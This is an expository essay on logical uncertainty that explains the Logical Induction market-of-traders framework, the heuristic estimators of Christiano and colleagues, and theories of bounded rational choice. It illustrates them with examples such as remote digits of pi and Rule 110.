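*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, covers every sentence of a formal language. It describes a market that opens once a day, where a "day" is a round of computation. Each sentence has shares that are worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and has to buy and sell at them. If a share in a sentence costs 50 cents on day n, the reasoner's credence in that sentence that day is 0.5.

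Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* adds theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices long before the proofs are found.

A *trader* is a program that places orders each day based on past and present prices. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Before all the answers are known, we value its shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that truth tables allow, given the theorems listed so far. Many of these assignments are logically impossible, like the situations that Hacking let a person treat as possible until she ruled them out. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all assignments still open on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

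The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. It would risk a limited amount until the theorem appeared on the list and then gain 50 cents a day, so these prices fail. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, though neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10.

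The logical induction criterion is much easier to meet than the standard Dutch book test. Ben fails the Dutch book test as soon as someone who has traced his blueprint can sell him one losing ticket. He fails the logical induction criterion only if a fast strategy could keep taking money from him forever while risking a limited amount, so losing 48 cents once doesn't count against him.

### How to set the prices

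*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets the criterion in four steps. It isn't obvious that any program could, since there are infinitely many traders and their orders depend on the prices the program sets.

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pairing of a program with a time limit of the permitted kind. If the program produces a valid order within its limit, the algorithm uses the order, and otherwise that trader does nothing for the day.
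2. Cap their losses. For each trader, the algorithm makes copies that can lose at most $1, $2, $3 and so on. When an order could push a copy past its cap in some assignment that is still open, the algorithm scales the order down.
3. Combine them. The copy of trader k with a cap of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and joins the market on day k. The weighted orders add up to the order of a single large trader. Because of the weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
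4. Find prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing.

The last step uses a *fixed point*, a set of prices that an adjustment rule leaves unchanged. The rule adds the size of the large trader's order to the price, but keeps the price between $0 and $1. For example, if the trader orders 6 − 10p shares of a sentence at price p, it orders nothing at 60 cents, so the price stays there. If it wanted to buy at every price, the price would rise to $1, where buying can't be profitable because no share is worth more, and if it wanted to sell at every price, the price would fall to $0, where selling can't be profitable either. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as small changes in price cause only small changes in the orders.

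*Logical Induction* requires traders to respond continuously to prices so that the market can always settle. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, the market could not settle at any price. A continuous trader has to taper off its purchases before it starts selling, so at some price it does neither.

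The algorithm usually can't find the fixed point exactly, so it searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its capped copies would gain without limit. The large trader would too, since it gets a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and can lose at most $2 on all the others. But the large trader's gains are limited, so no trader can exploit the market.

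### What follows from the criterion

Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors show that a trader would make unlimited profits if the theorem were false.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents per cycle with little at risk. Demski's troll can't keep an inductor's credence swinging forever, because traders would profit from every swing.

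The limiting prices are also coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and they obey the laws of probability for sentences that the axioms leave open. The limiting price of an open sentence is always strictly between 0 and 1. If it sank toward 0, a trader could buy one share for under 50 cents, another for under 25 cents, and so on, accumulating any number of shares for less than $1 in all. Some assignment of truth values not yet ruled out would always make every share worth a dollar. No program can compute the limiting prices, for the same reason that no program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic, but a program can compute the prices on any given day.

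Demski's 2012 prior is also coherent in the limit. Logical induction's main advantage is that its prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers every input. For each input n, the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, which may take centuries, but writing the sentence down takes almost no time. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent of profit and start again.

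The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them had turned out to be right, Hardy could trust a new one even if he was far from being able to prove it. The prices also come to reflect relations between sentences. On day n, the prices of "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" for input n add up to nearly $1, even when nobody can tell which of the three is correct.

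Certainty is harder to reach for a general law than for its instances. By day n, the price of "Peano arithmetic leads to no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches 1, however fast the computable function f grows (assuming the axioms are consistent). But the axioms neither prove nor disprove that they are consistent for proofs of every length, so the price of that claim never approaches 1, as Gaifman's condition would require. *Logical Induction* notes that no computable method can both satisfy that condition and be coherent in the limit.

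Logical inductors are also *calibrated*. Among the days when the price of the nth sentence is close to 80 cents, the share of true sentences settles near 80%, if it settles at all. It may not settle. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 1/2. But when each cluster ends, it makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones may swing from over 90% to under 10% and back. *Logical Induction* proves the stronger result that the average error approaches 0 for sequences where a fast program can check the earlier answers before the next price is due.

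### Distant digits of π

The digits of π give an example that combines these results. Let the nth sentence be "the A(n)-th decimal digit of π is 7", where A is the fast-growing Ackermann function used in the paper. A(4) is already too large to write out in decimal. Each sentence is short and can be proved or refuted, but the deductive process will take an unimaginably long time to do so.

Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n stayed near 15 cents. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sold one share each day would gain an average of 5 cents per share. If the price stayed near 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying. The trader must limit how many unsettled bets it holds, because every share it has sold might still cost it a dollar until the deductive process settles the bet. Over infinitely many days this delay doesn't matter, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

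The theorem assumes that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s on any infinite selection of days that a fast strategy can make using the day's number and the prices. Otherwise, a trader might be able to pick out days on which 7s were more common, say a fifth of the digits. It would buy on those days, and the price on them would have to rise to about 20 cents. Nobody has proved this assumption for π, but nobody knows of a pattern that would break it. Later, as the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to $0 or $1.

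This makes precise the judgment that 1/10 is the right credence for a remote digit. Savage's contestant could defend that credence by saying that no fast strategy would beat it in the long run, but that claim is about a whole sequence of digits, and her quiz question was about only one.

### An agent that knows her world's program

An agent who is certain of her description of the world can add it to the axioms. The deductive process then lists what follows from the description, including each row of cells as a simulation computes it. The inductor assigns probabilities to claims about rows that the simulation won't reach for a long time.

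Suppose a Rule 90 world starts with a single live cell, and on day n the agent wants to know whether that cell is live after 2^n steps. Direct simulation needs 4^n updates, which is about 10^18 by day 30. The answer is always "dead", since the middle entry in row 2^n of Pascal's triangle is even. Even if nobody tells the agent about Pascal's triangle, the price of "dead" must approach 1, because otherwise a trader that kept betting on "dead" would make unlimited profits. The agent can thus come to rely on a shortcut before having a proof that it works.

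There may be no such pattern in Rule 110. If a quarter of the cells she asks about turn out to be live, and no fast strategy can predict which, the price of "live" approaches 25 cents. Now suppose she asks about starting rows that encode programs that never stop, and her axioms can't prove this about any of them. For each row, the price of "it stops at some point" stays above 0 forever, so she never becomes certain that the program won't stop. But for any computable f, the price on day n of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows, so she stops expecting the programs to finish within any time limit she can compute.

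The same market can handle a mixture of logical and empirical uncertainty, such as Carla's. Its prices conditional on "the box holds M1" are the prices of a logical inductor that has this statement among its axioms. Today's price also approaches the inductor's current expectation of its later price. Similarly, Carla and Dora could not expect a calculation to move their credences in a particular direction.

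The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain today's price for any single statement. In the world whose number starts at 27, a logical inductor may price "the number at some point exceeds 9,000" at 3 cents today, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether they meet the criterion. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a logical inductor that still meets the criterion after every price on day 23 is set to 0.

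The agent also can't calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. The agent could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that was still too low after the named day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search will find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search will find a low price once the margin is small enough. No program can decide whether every sentence is a theorem, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

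The algorithm's running time is a further obstacle. To check a set of prices, it goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences in the day's orders, and each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. It may repeat this for a vast number of candidate sets. The traders have to be fast, but the inductor may take far longer than any of them, and sometimes longer than working out the answer directly. *Logical Induction* calls the account "ultimately impractical". An agent who is a small part of her world and has to act by a deadline could not run it.

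The algorithm also can't help Savage's contestant decide whether to compute her digit, because it prices whatever the traders trade. *ARCHES* points out that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation a given task needs.

Some of these limits are unavoidable because, as MacFie observed, a standard for methods has to cover many questions together. But such a standard could still apply to a finite number of questions within a stated time, which the logical induction criterion doesn't do.

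### Heuristic estimators

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. A number n near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, and so does n + 2. If we presume the two are independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1 in 52,900.

This estimate can be corrected, because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half the time they are both odd, and an odd number of this size has about one chance in 115 of being prime, so the estimate doubles to 1 in 26,450. The probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9 if the two numbers were independent, but for n and n + 2 it is only 1/3, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,300. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes lower it to about 1 in 40,000. None of these steps proves anything about a particular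 n, but together they explain why mathematicians expect such pairs never to run out.

A *heuristic estimator* is a procedure that would take a quantity and a list of arguments like these and return an estimate. It would presume independence unless an argument gave a reason not to. Christiano and colleagues distinguish heuristic estimation from running experiments or Monte Carlo simulations, so an estimator would not estimate 2/π by choosing random points. Unlike a logical inductor, it could answer a single question immediately, using whatever arguments it had.

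The method applies naturally to a world-description. Suppose that a share p of the cells in a row of Rule 110 are live, and presume that neighboring cells are independent. Five of the eight entries in the rule produce a live cell. Three of them need two live cells out of three and the other two need one, so the share in the next row is

3p²(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p)².

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.625, then 0.615, and soon settles at about 0.618. This estimate takes seconds to calculate and is roughly right. In simulations, rows that start at random settle mostly into a repeating background in which 8 of every 14 cells are live, or about 0.571. The estimate is too high because it treats neighboring cells as independent, although they depend on some of the same earlier cells. An argument that accounts for this dependence should improve it.

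Christiano and colleagues list conditions that an estimator should satisfy, and propose testing the idea on circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates. In such a circuit, presuming independence gives an estimate that "x and not-x" is true for a quarter of inputs, until someone points out that both halves depend on x. They do not have an estimator that works in general, and their main open problem is whether one can accept sound uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. Someone could also mislead an estimator by choosing which corrections to present. Anyone who heard only the correction for even numbers, for example, would keep the estimate of 1 in 26,450.

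*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An estimator would violate this by returning 0.618 for Rule 110 while predicting that the true share was lower. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit. The paper also states a "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to the estimator. This assumption is optimistic. If some patterns in mathematics have no such explanation, an estimator may never account for them, however many arguments it receives.

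### Choosing as well as believing

Inductors and estimators produce credences, but an agent also has to act. I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from "type II" rationality, which takes them into account. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses a different standard, *bounded optimality*, which applies to the agent's program rather than its individual decisions. An agent meets it if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such an agent doesn't have to work out whether each calculation is worth making, because the choice of program already determines how it uses its time. But finding the best program for a complicated environment may take far more computation than the agent will ever have.

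Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply an idea like logical induction to choices. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each hypothesis picks an option and predicts its reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose options then yield them.

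Suppose that every day the agent chooses between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a new remote digit of π is 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of 50 cents. The agent tries the ticket from time to time and collects only about 10 cents on average, so it has no reason to keep following that recommendation. Another hypothesis recommends the sure 15 cents and predicts its payoff correctly. The agent comes to choose well without computing any digits or having coherent credences about them.

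The theory doesn't assume logical omniscience, so it also covers environments that contain descriptions or predictions of the agent, where that assumption can lead to contradictions. A game can be such an environment, because the other players try to predict what the agent will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies that several of their agents can settle into when they play each other. Folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain many different outcomes, including cooperation, so this result probably rules out fewer outcomes than one might hope. Like the logical induction criterion, the standard concerns long-run behavior, so an agent can meet it and still choose badly in any particular decision.

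### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these ideas and found new limits, but the main gaps remain. Levine describes programs that search for proofs that their opponents will cooperate. These programs could get degrees of confidence from a logical inductor, but those estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate by the time a program has to choose. Mercier and colleagues prove limits on computable inductive logics.

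*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a certain kind of self-consistent predictor exists for environments that may contain other learners. The predictor relies on an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. The predictor's forecasts depend on the oracle's answers, and those answers have to match what the predictor would forecast. The proof breaks this circle with a pair, consisting of a set of answers and a predictor, that a suitable mapping leaves unchanged. Logical induction breaks the circle between prices and orders in much the same way, but an ordinary program can then search for approximate prices. The 2025 proof establishes that a suitable oracle exists, but this does not give a reasoner with limited computation a way to consult one.
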